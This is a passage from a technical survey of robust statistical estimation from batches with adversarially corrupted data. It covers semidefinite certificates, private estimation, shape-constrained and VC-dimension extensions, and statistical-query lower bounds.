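- a selector for each batch, equal to 1 if the program keeps the batch and 0 if it discards it, with at most βm zeros;
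- a repaired version of each batch, which must equal the observed frequencies if the selector is 1 and can be any distribution over the k symbols if it is 0;
- k numbers λ(1), …, λ(k), whose sum is at most a constant times β log(1/β)/n.

Let q be the average of the repaired batches, and let D be their observed covariance minus the covariance predicted from q. The main constraint is that diag(λ(1), …, λ(k)) − D has no negative eigenvalues.

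The constraint bounds the variance gap of every subset at once. For any sign vector y it gives

yᵀDy ≤ Σ λ(i)·y(i)² = Σ λ(i),

because each y(i)² is 1. The left-hand side is four times the gap of the subset that y represents, so no gap can exceed a quarter of the sum of the λ's. In this way k numbers replace 2^k inequalities.

This bound is tight in the four-symbol example from the previous section. The largest eigenvalue of its matrix D is 0.00335, so setting every λ(i) to 0.00335 satisfies the constraint. The λ's then sum to 0.0134, and a quarter of that is 0.00335, which equals the gap of the attacked set {1, 2}, so no smaller sum would work.

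Honest data must also satisfy the constraint, or the system might have no solution. With enough honest batches, the absolute value of every subset's gap is at most some ρ of order β log(1/β)/n. Each row of D sums to zero, so yᵀDy is at most 4ρ for every sign vector y. Kamath and colleagues then use the symmetric Grothendieck inequality to show that the sum of D(i, j)·X(i, j) is at most 2.3 · 4ρ for every matrix X of inner products of unit vectors.

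The last step uses semidefinite duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value, so the largest value of the sum over all such X equals the smallest possible sum of λ's for a diagonal matrix lying above D. Honest data therefore have suitable λ's that add up to at most 9.2ρ. Dividing by four bounds every gap by 2.3ρ, so replacing the exponentially long list of inequalities loses at most a factor of 2.3.

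One solution to the program keeps the uncorrupted batches and restores the others to what they contained before the adversary overwrote them. The algorithm does not have access to these contents, but it only needs such a solution to exist.

### Why the predicted variance must depend on the mean

The certificate's accuracy depends on predicting the variance from q instead of using the upper bound 1/(4n). Let δ = q(S) − p(S) be the error on a subset S. At most 2βm batches are corrupted or discarded, and the remaining repaired batches are honest data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds δ² by a term of order β² log(1/β)/n plus 4β times the difference between two second moments. The larger moment averages the squared distance from p(S) over all repaired batches, and the smaller includes only the honest batches that the program kept.

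The certificate limits the larger moment to q(S)(1−q(S))/n + δ², plus a term of order β log(1/β)/n. The smaller moment is at least p(S)(1−p(S))/n, minus a term of the same order. Combining these bounds gives

δ² ≤ O(β² log(1/β)/n) + (4β/n)·[q(S)(1−q(S)) − p(S)(1−p(S))] + 4βδ².

The expression in brackets is at most |δ|, because r(1−r) never changes faster than r does. The middle term is therefore at most 4β|δ|/n, which is at most δ²/4 + 16β²/n². For small β, we can move the δ² terms to the left-hand side. The remaining terms are of order β² log(1/β)/n, so the error is of order β√(log(1/β)/n).

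If the certificate used the upper bound 1/(4n) in place of q(S)(1−q(S))/n, the bracket could be close to 1/4 on a rare set, however small δ was. The middle term would then be about β/n, which leaves the error of order √(β/n) noted in the previous section. The 2019 moment method with t = 2 has the same weakness, which is why it needed higher moments.

Kamath and colleagues relax the system to a semidefinite program over pseudo-expectations of degree 6, which assign values to products of up to six unknowns. Degree 6 is enough for every step of the accuracy proof, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step determines that degree. The algorithm returns the pseudo-expectation of q, with no filtering or rounding afterwards.

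The program has polynomial size but is far too large to solve. In the phone example, with k = 1,000 symbols and about 43,000 batches, the repaired batches alone have 43 million entries. The standard form of a degree-6 program uses a matrix with a row for every product of up to three unknowns, which is more than 10^22 rows here.

### Hiding one person's whole batch

Kamath and colleagues designed the certificate to protect the privacy of the people who supply the batches. Differential privacy with parameter ε requires that replacing one person's data change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Their version protects a person's whole batch, such as everything a phone user has typed, not just a single sample. Pure privacy always satisfies this bound, while approximate privacy allows a small additive violation.

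To get privacy, the algorithm scores each candidate distribution and then chooses one at random, favouring low scores. A candidate's score is the smallest number of batches that the program must discard to have a solution whose mean is within about r of the candidate, where r is the desired error. The score is low for candidates near the honest average and high for distant ones.

Replacing one person's batch changes any score by at most 1, because the program can discard that batch as well. The algorithm picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(−cε·score) for a constant c, so one replacement changes these probabilities only by a bounded factor. Kamath and colleagues draw the candidate in polynomial time using a general method that Hopkins, Kamath, Majid and Narayanan published in 2023. The method requires that a mixture of two candidates never scores worse than both, which holds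 because a weighted average of two pseudo-expectations is also a pseudo-expectation.

For the result to be accurate, the good candidates must outweigh the bad ones, and in k dimensions there are far more bad ones. The volume of candidates within a given distance grows like the k-th power of that distance, so the penalty ε·score has to reach order k. Moving the estimate by r takes a share of about r√n of the batches, so candidates just beyond that distance have scores around r√n·m. This gives a requirement of order k/(r√n·ε) batches. The full bound for pure privacy, up to logarithmic factors and with a constant chance of failure, is

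k/(r²n) + k/(r√n·ε) + k/ε.

The first term is the number of batches needed without privacy. With k = 1,000, n = 100, r = 0.02 and ε = 1, the three terms are 25,000, 5,000 and 1,000, so privacy adds about a quarter to the data requirement. With a stricter ε = 0.1, the last two terms become 50,000 and 10,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

No purely private method can beat this bound by more than logarithmic factors, and Kamath and colleagues' algorithm is the first to reach it in polynomial time. Earlier algorithms either took exponential time or were efficient only for approximate privacy. The private estimator also tolerates corrupted batches if r is at least a constant times β√(log(1/β)/n).

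### When honest sources differ

Differences between honest sources also increase the observed variance, as in the previous section's example of phone users. If source b gives a subset S the probability p_b(S), the increase is roughly the variance of p_b(S) across sources. Every p_b(S) is within η of p(S), so the increase can be as large as η², and larger batches do not reduce it.

The threshold for identical sources is of order β log(1/β)/n, so differences between honest users alone can trigger removals once η exceeds about √(β log(1/β)/n). With β = 0.1, this value falls from 0.048 for batches of 100 samples to 0.0048 for batches of 10,000.

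Batches from an honest minority can be indistinguishable from corrupted ones. Suppose a tenth of the phone users speak a dialect in which S has probability 0.6, while it is 0.5 for everyone else. With n = 100, the variance gap on S is about 0.0009. The data would look the same if S had probability 0.5 for all honest users and an adversary drew a tenth of the batches from a distribution that gives S probability 0.6. No algorithm can tell these cases apart, and one that makes no allowance for honest variation may remove the dialect speakers. Removing them changes the estimate of p(S) only from 0.51 to 0.50, but the estimate then describes only the majority.

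The algorithms allow for η in different ways. Qiao and Valiant fit mixtures of binomials over a window of width 4η, and Jain and Orlitsky adjust their parameters. The 2019 moment method gives each batch its own candidate distribution, which may differ from the common mean by up to 5η in any sign direction. The method measures each batch's deviation from its own candidate, so differences between sources do not count as deviations.

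The 2020 filter raises its stopping threshold to order η² + β log(1/β)/n in the proofs, but the pseudocode has η in place of η². The difference matters when η is smaller than β, because with a threshold of order η the proof would allow an error of order √(βη). For β = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this is 0.01, ten times η.

In the 2026 certificate, the limit on the sum of the λ's rises to order

β log(1/β)/n + η/n + η².

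The η/n term accounts for the change in sampling variance, because p_b(S)(1−p_b(S)) can differ from p(S)(1−p(S)) by up to η. With β = 0.1, n = 100 and η = 0.05, the three terms are 0.0023, 0.0005 and 0.0025, so the limit more than doubles.

A higher threshold lets the adversary move the estimate further. If the threshold rises by η², corrupted batches at distance d from the truth can escape detection as long as βd² is at most about η². They can then move the estimate by an extra βd, which is at most about √β·η. This is less than η, and Qiao and Valiant's lower bound shows that an error of η is unavoidable anyway. Each of these algorithms therefore incurs only an additional error of order η.

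The user has to supply η as well as β. If η is set too low, differences among honest batches can cause removals that the proofs do not cover. If it is set too high, corrupted batches can shift the estimate further. For example, with β = 0.1, setting η to 0.2 when its true value is 0.01 lets them shift the estimate by about 0.06 more.

### How the algorithms compare

The table gives the orders of magnitude that each theorem guarantees. The listed errors assume η = 0, and each algorithm's error gains a term of order η when honest sources differ. The batch count for the 2019 method has η in the denominator, so for identical sources the user sets η to a small positive value such as β/√n.

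| Algorithm | Corrupted fraction β | Batches needed | Running time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, all subsets | below 1/900 | (k + n)/β² | exponential in k | β/√n |
| Jain and Orlitsky | up to 0.4 | k/(β² log(1/β)) | polynomial | β√(log(1/β)/n) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019, fixed t | no explicit limit | k^O(t)·n^t/(βη)² | polynomial, with exponent of order t² | β^(1−1/t)·√(t/n) |
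| Chen and colleagues, 2019, t near log(1/β) | no explicit limit | polynomial in k^log(1/β) | polynomial in k^log(1/β) | β√(log(1/β)/n) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020, arbitrary target | below a small constant | k²/β², up to logarithms | polynomial | β√(log(1/β)/n) |
| Kamath and colleagues, 2026 | below a constant under 1/20 | k/(β² log(1/β)) | polynomial, degree-6 program | β√(log(1/β)/n) |

Among the polynomial-time algorithms with near-optimal error, Jain and Orlitsky's has the widest proven range of β and needs no more batches than the others for an arbitrary target. It is also the only one with explicit constants in its error bound. The 2020 filter is simpler to run because it needs neither rounding nor random deletions, but its theorem gives no numerical guarantee for a particular data set. The 2026 program is the only one that provides privacy, but it requires too much computation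 to run as written.

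## Using known shape to need fewer batches

All the polynomial-time guarantees for an arbitrary target require a number of batches that grows at least linearly in k. With a million symbols and β = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million batches. Honest data alone would require about as many.

To see why, suppose the symbols come in k/2 pairs. In each pair, one symbol has probability (1+c)/k and the other (1−c)/k, and a separate coin flip decides which is more likely. A learner that gets this wrong in a third of the pairs is c/3 away from p in total variation distance. Identifying the more likely symbol takes on the order of 1/c² samples from that pair, but each pair receives only about 2N/k of the N samples, so N must be of order k/c². An error of order β/√n corresponds to c of the same order, so the learner needs on the order of kn/β² samples, or k/β² batches.

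The argument relies on a target whose probabilities can rise and fall freely from one symbol to the next. In many applications, though, the symbols have a natural order and their probabilities change regularly along it. For the demand curve in the opening section, Chen and colleagues (2019) list the possible prices in increasing order and let p(i) be the probability that a customer would buy at the i-th price but not at the next. An economist may be willing to assume that p is monotone (always falling or always rising) or log-concave, meaning that the logarithms of its probabilities form a concave curve, as they do for a bell shape.

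Chen and colleagues treat such shapes together by approximating them with piecewise polynomials. A distribution has s pieces of degree d if we can cut the ordered symbols into s intervals and write p(i) on each as a polynomial of degree at most d. A histogram with s steps is the case d = 0. The number of pieces needed depends on the shape and the accuracy required. For a log-concave target, about 1/√ε straight-line pieces are enough for an approximation error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, an error of 0.01 takes ten pieces. A monotone target can need on the order of log(k)/ε steps, which is about 700 for the same error and k = 1000 symbols, so knowing that p is monotone saves little until k is much larger.

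### Checking only unions of intervals

Knowing the shape helps because it limits the sets on which two candidate distributions can differ most. Let p and q both have s pieces of degree d. Cutting the symbols wherever either distribution starts a new piece gives at most 2s−1 intervals, and on each of them p − q is a polynomial of degree at most d, which changes sign at most d times. Counting the changes at the cuts as well, p − q changes sign fewer than 2s(d+1) times in all. The symbols to which p gives more probability than q therefore form a union of at most

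ℓ = s(d+1)

intervals. Since p and q differ most on that set, their total variation distance is the largest disagreement over unions of at most ℓ intervals.

An estimator can now work in two stages. It first finds a pooled estimate q whose mass is within τ of p's on every union of at most ℓ intervals. This q may still be far from p in total variation distance, because the first stage doesn't bound its errors on more scattered sets. The estimator then picks the piecewise polynomial closest to q on these unions. If p is a piecewise polynomial, the chosen polynomial is also within τ of q, so it is within 2τ of p on these unions and hence in total variation distance. If p is only within a distance a of some piecewise polynomial, the bound becomes 2τ + 3a. Jayadev Acharya, Ilias Diakonikolas, Jerry Li and Ludwig Schmidt published an efficient algorithm for the fit in 2017.

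Less data is needed because the union bound covers fewer subsets. A thousand symbols have 2^1000 subsets, but only about 3 × 10^23 of these are unions of at most five intervals, so the natural logarithm of the count falls from 693 to 54. There are still far too many unions to check individually.

### Sparsity in the Haar basis

The weighted filter from the previous section searches over matrices Σ that include yyᵀ for every sign vector y. Honest batches must behave well for every matrix in the search, so searching a smaller set requires fewer batches. Ideally the search would include yyᵀ only for sign vectors with at most 2ℓ sign changes, which represent unions of at most ℓ intervals. But a semidefinite program cannot directly limit the number of sign changes.

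Chen and colleagues replaced this condition with one on the vector's coordinates in the Haar wavelet basis. Apart from one constant vector, each vector in this basis compares the two halves of a block of symbols. The blocks range from the whole alphabet down to neighbouring pairs. With eight symbols, for example, the set {3, 4, 5} has the sign vector y = (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). The table gives y's coordinate for each Haar vector, followed by that coordinate multiplied by the size of the vector's nonzero entries.

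| Haar vector | Coordinate of y | Scaled coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√8 | −0.71 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√8 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)/2 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 0 |

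Three coordinates are zero because y is constant on their blocks, which makes the two halves of each block cancel. A coordinate can be nonzero only if its block contains a sign change, and each sign change lies in at most one block of each size. There are log₂k block sizes, so a vector with c sign changes has at most c·log₂k + 1 nonzero coordinates. With two sign changes, the limit is 7 of 8 coordinates in this example and 21 of 1,024 when there are 1,024 symbols. A vector that alternates between +1 and −1 over 1,024 symbols has 512 nonzero coordinates.

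Sparsity alone would allow some harmful vectors. For example, (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same length as y and only one nonzero Haar coordinate. With k symbols, the corresponding entries are ±√(k/2), or about ±23 for 1,024 symbols, and sampling noise in such a direction is too large to control with few batches. The scaling excludes these vectors because a sign vector's scaled coordinates never exceed 1 in absolute value, and the example has a scaled coordinate of 2.

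The program of Chen and colleagues (2020) constrains the matrix Σ. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the Haar vectors, so that HΣHᵀ expresses Σ in the Haar basis. The program keeps the filter's earlier conditions on Σ and also requires the scaled entries of HΣHᵀ to be at most 1 in absolute value. It limits the sum of their absolute values and the sum of their squares as a substitute for requiring sparsity. All these constraints are convex, so the program can still be solved in polynomial time.

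For Σ = yyᵀ, the absolute values of the scaled entries add up to the square of the corresponding sum for y. That sum is 3 in the example, so the total is 9. In general, the total can reach (c·log₂k + 1)². The paper omits the square from this limit, but the proof needs it, because the unsquared limit is 7 in the example and would exclude the set {3, 4, 5}.

The rest of the filter is unchanged, except that it finishes by fitting a piecewise polynomial to the weighted pooled estimate.

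### How many batches each method needs

Chen and colleagues' 2019 algorithm combines the Haar constraint with their higher-moment program. For a fixed moment t, the number of batches it needs is polynomial in s and d and grows only as a power of log k. Near-optimal error requires a larger t, and the number of batches then becomes quasi-polynomial in s, d, n and 1/β.

The 2020 filter reaches that error in polynomial time with about

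s²d²·log³(k)/β²

batches, up to further logarithmic factors. The form of this bound reflects the size of the search. A matrix yyᵀ has up to about (ℓ log k)² nonzero entries in the Haar basis, and choosing a position for each among k² possibilities contributes another factor of log k. Any method needs at least order sd/β² batches, and Chen and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve this.

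In concurrent work, Jain and Orlitsky made the number of batches needed independent of k. The algorithm in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* cuts the line into cells that each hold an equal share of the pooled samples, then treats the cells as symbols and runs their original deletion algorithm on them. A union of ℓ intervals has at most 2ℓ endpoints, so rounding it to whole cells changes its mass by at most about the mass of 2ℓ cells. Corrupted samples affect the cuts, but more than half of the pooled samples are honest, so no cell can hold more than about twice an equal share of the honest samples.

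To keep the rounding error down to β/√n, the algorithm needs on the order of ℓ√n/β cells. Learning an arbitrary distribution over that many symbols takes on the order of

ℓ√n/β³

batches, which is linear in sd but larger than the lower bound by a factor of √n/β. That factor is 100 when n = 100 and β = 0.1.

*Robust Density Estimation from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2021) removed the extra factor. Its algorithm also cuts the line into cells, but at several resolutions, each with twice as many cells as the one before. Any interval of fine cells splits into at most two cells from each resolution, plus one interval of the coarsest cells. With 16 cells, for example, the interval from cell 4 to cell 13 consists of cell 4, two blocks of four cells, and cell 13. So it is enough to estimate the mass accurately, at each resolution, for every set of at most 2ℓ cells. Such a set can be written as a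 vector of zeros and ones with few ones, and a semidefinite program can approximate these vectors more tightly than vectors with few sign changes.

The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs on the order of ℓ/β² batches, up to logarithmic factors. Jain states this requirement as ℓ/Δ² samples, where Δ = β√(log(1/β)/n) is the order of the error. An estimator given only honest samples needs the same number, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires β to be below a constant and n to be at least some power of log(1/β). With fewer batches, a modified version has an error of about √(ℓ/(nm)), the same as with honest data.

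The table below applies the formulas to a five-step histogram (ℓ = 5) with β = 0.1 and n = 100. The figures omit constants and all logarithms except log³(k) (base 2), so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method | Batches | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about shape | k/β² | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | ℓ²·log³(k)/β² | 2.5 million | 20 million |
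| Jain and Orlitsky, 2020 | ℓ√n/β³ | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2021 | ℓ/β² | 500 | 500 |
| Honest data only | ℓ/β² | 500 | 500 |

The words people type on a phone have no natural order, so their probabilities have no shape to exploit. The interval method can still help if the company wants only the most common words. Any set of ℓ words is a union of ℓ one-word intervals, whatever order we put the words in, so an estimate that is accurate on unions of ℓ intervals is accurate on every set of ℓ words. The set of ℓ words with the highest estimated probability then has a true probability within order Δ of the best possible. Finding the five most likely corrections of a misspelling therefore takes on the order of 5/β² batches, however large the dictionary is.

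### Families of finite VC dimension

Intervals are one example of a more general rule. Suppose we want the estimate to be accurate on every set in a family F. The family shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in F contains that subset and none of the group's other points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F is the size V of the largest group that F shatters. Single intervals have VC dimension 2 because they shatter any two points on a line but no three, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Unions of at most ℓ intervals have VC dimension 2ℓ, and the family of all subsets of k symbols has VC dimension k.

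With N honest samples, the pooled estimate is within order √(V/N) of p on every set in F. The main theorem of *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* extends this to corrupted batches. If β is at most 0.4 and there are at least on the order of

(V·log(n/β) + log(1/δ))/β²

batches, then with probability at least 1 − δ a procedure finds a collection of batches whose pooled estimate is within order β√(log(1/β)/n) of p on every set in F. The collection keeps at least a share 1 − β/6 of the honest batches. Setting V = k recovers the requirement for an arbitrary target, apart from logarithms.

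A family such as all intervals on the real line is infinite, so the procedure first replaces F with a finite list, chosen so that every set in F differs from some listed set on at most a fraction β/√n of the pooled samples. The list can have on the order of (√n/β)^V entries, and the logarithm of that number gives the V·log(n/β) term in the batch count. The procedure then looks for listed sets with high corruption scores and deletes batches as in Jain and Orlitsky's original algorithm. With V = 10, n = 100 and β = 0.1, the list could have more than 10^20 entries. The theorem shows how much data is enough, but it gives no faster way to search the list for a general family.

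### Continuous data and classification

No method can learn an arbitrary distribution on a continuous range, even from honest data. Suppose that a thousand samples come either from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] or from a uniform choice among 100 million points scattered at random in that interval. In the second case, the chance that any value repeats is about 0.5 percent, so the samples almost always look like samples from the first. Yet the two distributions are at distance 1, because the finite set of points has probability 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

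Assuming that p lies in or near a known class of distributions makes the problem solvable. The class's Yatracos family consists of the sets where one member of the class has higher density than another. The total variation distance between any two members equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to a set in this family. If the family has finite VC dimension V, the general theorem applies to it. Choosing the member of the class that best fits the cleaned data then gives an error of at most three times p's distance from the class, plus order β√(log(1/β)/n). This covers, for example, normal distributions in any fixed dimension d, for which V grows roughly as d².

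The same framework applies to classification, where each sample is an observation x with a label of 0 or 1, and the aim is to choose a rule from a given class that predicts the label almost as well as the best rule in the class. A rule's error rate is the probability that it predicts 1 and the label is 0, plus the probability that it predicts 0 and the label is 1, so it is the sum of the masses of two sets of labelled observations. If the cleaned data give every such mass to within τ, they give every rule's error rate to within 2τ, and the rule with the lowest error rate on the cleaned data has a true error rate at most 4τ above that of the best rule. With the number of batches determined by the VC dimension of these sets, this excess error is of order β√(log(1/β)/n).

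The excess error cannot fall below order β/√n, and the proof reuses the disguised coins. Suppose every x is the same point, one rule predicts 1 and another predicts 0, and the label is 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ. If γ is a small multiple of β/√n, the adversary can make the two cases indistinguishable, so the learner's prediction cannot depend on which one holds. The error rates of any prediction in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The best rule's error rate is ½ − γ in both cases, so the excess is at least γ in one of them.

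Efficient algorithms exist mainly for data on a line. They cover piecewise polynomial targets, which can approximate log-concave distributions, normal distributions and mixtures of these. They also cover rules that predict 1 on at most ℓ intervals, such as a rule that flags a sensor reading as faulty when it is too low or too high. Jain and Orlitsky learn such rules from about ℓ/β² batches, and Wolfgang Maass's 1994 algorithm finds the best rule on the cleaned data. For normal distributions in many dimensions and for general classes of rules, the theorem guarantees only that the batches contain enough information.

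## Evidence that fast algorithms cannot do better

For an arbitrary target, corruption forces an error of order β/√n on every method, while the polynomial-time algorithms reach order β√(log(1/β)/n). The extra factor, √log(1/β), grows very slowly as β shrinks. It is 1.5 when β = 0.1, 2.6 when β = 0.001 and 3.7 when β is one in a million. In practice it matters less than the constant of 50 in Jain and Orlitsky's theorem. The theoretical question is whether every polynomial-time algorithm must incur this factor.

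Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the gap was plausibly unavoidable, by analogy with estimating the mean of a Gaussian (normal) distribution from corrupted data, where there was already evidence for a gap of the same size. In October 2026 Kamath and colleagues proved a version of this guess for batches, for one broad class of algorithms.

### The Gaussian precedent

In the Gaussian problem, each point is a single draw from a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. An adversary may change a share β of the points, and the task is to estimate the mean. The best possible error is of order β in any dimension, and filters achieve an error of order β√log(1/β).

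*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) shows that filters are nearly optimal among statistical query algorithms, which see data only through approximate averages. To reduce the factor √log(1/β) to any smaller power of the logarithm, such an algorithm needs either a number of averages exponential in a power of d, or averages accurate to within a power of 1/d whose exponent grows without bound as β shrinks.

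For Gaussians, an algorithm that filters on higher moments removes the logarithmic factor in time d^O(√log(1/β)). The gap in the Gaussian case is therefore between what algorithms can achieve in polynomial time and in slightly more than polynomial time. Higher moments do not help the 2019 batch algorithm of Chen and colleagues in the same way, because its error bound contains the logarithm even at the best choice of t, and higher moments make the bound worse.

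### Algorithms that see only averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s. In the batch version, the algorithm learns about the batches only through queries. Each query consists of a function φ that assigns every possible batch a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The algorithm receives a number within τ of the average of φ over all batches, including corrupted ones. It can choose each query based on earlier replies, but it must succeed for any errors within the tolerance.

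For example, if φ is the share of a batch's samples that fall in S, the reply is the pooled estimate of p(S) to within τ. Someone with real data can answer a query by averaging φ over about 1/τ² batches. The tolerance therefore corresponds to the amount of data, and the number of queries is a lower bound on the running time.

Filters fit this description quite well. The pooled estimate takes one query per symbol, and the observed covariance takes one per pair of symbols, or about half a million for 1,000 symbols. The semidefinite program then uses only the resulting matrix. Downweighting fits too, because a batch's weight depends only on its own frequencies and on what the algorithm computed in earlier rounds. The highest score of any batch is not an average, but an upper limit on the scores can replace it. Jain and Orlitsky's random deletions have no direct equivalent, but weights can replace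 them. Moment methods use averages of products of t frequencies instead of two.

The match is loose on the amount of data. Errors in the entries of a covariance matrix can add up, so a filter that must withstand the worst-case errors needs a tolerance of about β log(1/β)/(nk²). With k = 1,000, n = 100 and β = 0.1, the tolerance is 2 × 10^−9, and guaranteeing it would take on the order of 10^17 batches. Real sampling errors mostly cancel, so the same filter needs only tens of thousands of batches, up to constant factors. Lower bounds in this model are therefore much more informative about the gap between polynomial and exponential running time than about exact numbers of batches.

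Qiao and Valiant's slow estimator can also be written as a statistical query algorithm. For every subset S and every count j from 0 to n, it queries the fraction of batches with exactly j samples in S. This takes (n+1)·2^k queries with a tolerance of about β/n. Statistical query algorithms can therefore reach error of order β/√n with exponentially many queries, so a lower bound has to show that polynomially many are too few.

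### Hiding a biased half of the alphabet

Kamath and colleagues begin with a test between two cases. In the first, the target is uniform over k symbols and every batch is honest. In the second, the target slightly favours a hidden half S of the symbols. The symbols are divided into pairs and S contains one from each pair, so there are 2^(k/2) possible choices of S. The target gives each symbol in S probability (1+2Δ)/k and every other symbol (1−2Δ)/k, so its distance from uniform is Δ.

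An estimator with error at most Δ/4 would distinguish the two cases, because its estimate would be within Δ/4 of uniform in the first and at least 3Δ/4 away in the second. So if no statistical query algorithm can distinguish them with a given budget, none can estimate the distribution to within Δ/4 with that budget either.

In the second case, the adversary tries to make the batches look uniform. It only needs to control how many of a batch's n samples fall in S. That count follows a binomial distribution with success probability ½ if the target is uniform and ½ + Δ if it is biased. Under either target, all batches with the same count are equally likely. The adversary can therefore choose a new distribution of counts, draw a count from it, and generate a random batch with that count.

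The new distribution must be close to the biased binomial, because the adversary can change only a fraction β of the batches. It must also have the same first t moments as the fair binomial, that is, the same average count, average squared count, and so on up to the t-th power.

The mirror-image attack described earlier does this for t = 1, because it can restore the average share in S to its value under a uniform target. But it also lowers the variance of the shares, so a query about squared counts in S would detect it. To match the second moment too, the adversary must spend part of its budget correcting the variance, which leaves less for hiding the bias. The bias it can hide therefore shrinks as t grows.

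For general t, Kamath and colleagues correct the biased binomial on an interval around n/2 by adding a polynomial of degree t in the count. Its t+1 coefficients are just enough to keep the total probability at 1 and to set the t moments. Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun (2022) had used this technique in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Discrete Product Distributions* for strings of independent bits, where the hidden object is a set of positions instead of a set of symbols.

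The logarithm comes from the width of the interval, which is of order √(n log(1/β)). To hide the bias, the adversary has to lower the average count by nΔ. Moving a share β of the batches across the interval lowers it by order β√(n log(1/β)), so the largest bias it can hide is of order

Δ ≈ β√(log(1/β)/n).

A much wider interval would not work, because the correction subtracts probability from some counts, and the binomial probabilities far from the centre are too small for this. If n is smaller than log(1/β), the batch size limits the interval's width and Δ is of order β, which is why the theorem below contains min{1, ·}. For such small batches, pooling all the samples already achieves an error of order β.

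### Why the hidden half is hard to find

If the first t moments match, any t samples from a corrupted batch have exactly the same joint distribution as t independent uniform draws, even when S is known. So only relations among more than t samples of the same batch carry information about the bias.

A query must also be aimed at roughly the right half. For two halves S and T, let ρ be the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Write f_S(x) for the probability of batch x under the corrupted distribution for S, divided by its probability under the uniform target, minus 1. Kamath and colleagues expand f_S into products of signs, one for each sample, where the sign is +1 if the sample falls in S and −1 otherwise. Moment matching removes every product of between one and t signs. For a uniform symbol, the signs for S and T have an average product of ρ, so a product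 of j signs contributes in proportion to ρ^j. It follows that

|average of f_S·f_T over uniform batches| ≤ 2|ρ|^(t+1).

If two halves agree on 55 percent of the pairs, ρ is 0.1, and for t = 3 the bound is 0.0002. When k is large, most pairs of halves have an even smaller |ρ|, since two random halves have |ρ| above k^(−1/4) with probability at most 2·exp(−√k/8).

This makes each query nearly useless. Suppose that the replies are always the averages for uniform batches. Such a reply misleads the algorithm about a half S, without breaking the rules, whenever the true average for S is within the tolerance of it. If the tolerance is at least 2k^(−(t+1)/8), the near-orthogonality of the f's implies that one query can rule out at most a fraction 2k^((t+1)/4)·exp(−√k/8) of the halves. A successful algorithm therefore needs at least

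k^(−(t+1)/4)·exp(√k/8)/6

queries, which exceeds exp(√k/24) once k is large enough for the given t. The table shows the two alternatives for an alphabet of a million symbols.

| Moments matched, t | Tolerance must be finer than | Batches for one such query, about | Or queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 250 | 10^50 |
| 7 | 2 × 10^−6 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^41 |
| 16 | 4 × 10^−13 | 8 × 10^24 | 10^28 |

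For 1,000 symbols, the formula gives less than one query even for t = 1, so it places no limit on the phone example.

### What the theorem rules out

For every t there is a constant c_t such that, for all large enough k, any statistical query algorithm with error at most

(c_t/4)·β·min{1, √(log(1/β)/n)}

must use either a tolerance finer than 2k^(−(t+1)/8) or at least exp(√k/24) queries. The bound holds for every batch size and every β up to 1/4. Given any polynomial budget, we can choose t large enough for the theorem to apply. If an algorithm's tolerance is never finer than k^(−2), for example, t = 16 is enough. So no statistical query algorithm whose budget is a fixed polynomial in k, n and 1/β can achieve a smaller order of error across all parameter values. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm, combined with simple pooling for very small batches, achieves exactly this order.

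The theorem determines how the error scales, but not the constant factor. The proof takes c_t to be at most 1/16, so the largest error it rules out is at most β√(log(1/β)/n)/64. Qiao and Valiant's earlier lower bound of β/(2√(2n)), which applies to every algorithm, is larger for any β that could occur in practice. The theorem's bound exceeds it only when log(1/β) is above 512, meaning β is below about 10^−222.

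Since c_t depends on t, more computation might reduce the error, as it does for Gaussians. The theorem allows for a method that reaches error of order β/√n in time k^O(√log(1/β)), but the literature described here contains no such method for batches. The theorem also does not bound the number of batches an algorithm needs.

Statistical queries concern a distribution, so Kamath and colleagues let the adversary change the distribution of batches by up to β in total variation. An adversary that overwrites real batches can do almost the same. It pairs each honest batch with a draw from the corrupted distribution so that the two differ with probability at most β/20, then overwrites the batches that differ. The probability that it needs to overwrite more than its budget of βm batches is exponentially small in βm.

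An adversary that can only add batches cannot carry out this attack. By the same reasoning as for the variance gap, added batches that hide a bias of Δ contribute at least on the order of Δ²/β to the variance of the shares. The total can match the variance of uniform batches only if

Δ ≤ β/(2√(n(1−β))),

up to a negligible correction. Matching two moments thus already limits this adversary to a bias of order β/√n, with no logarithm.

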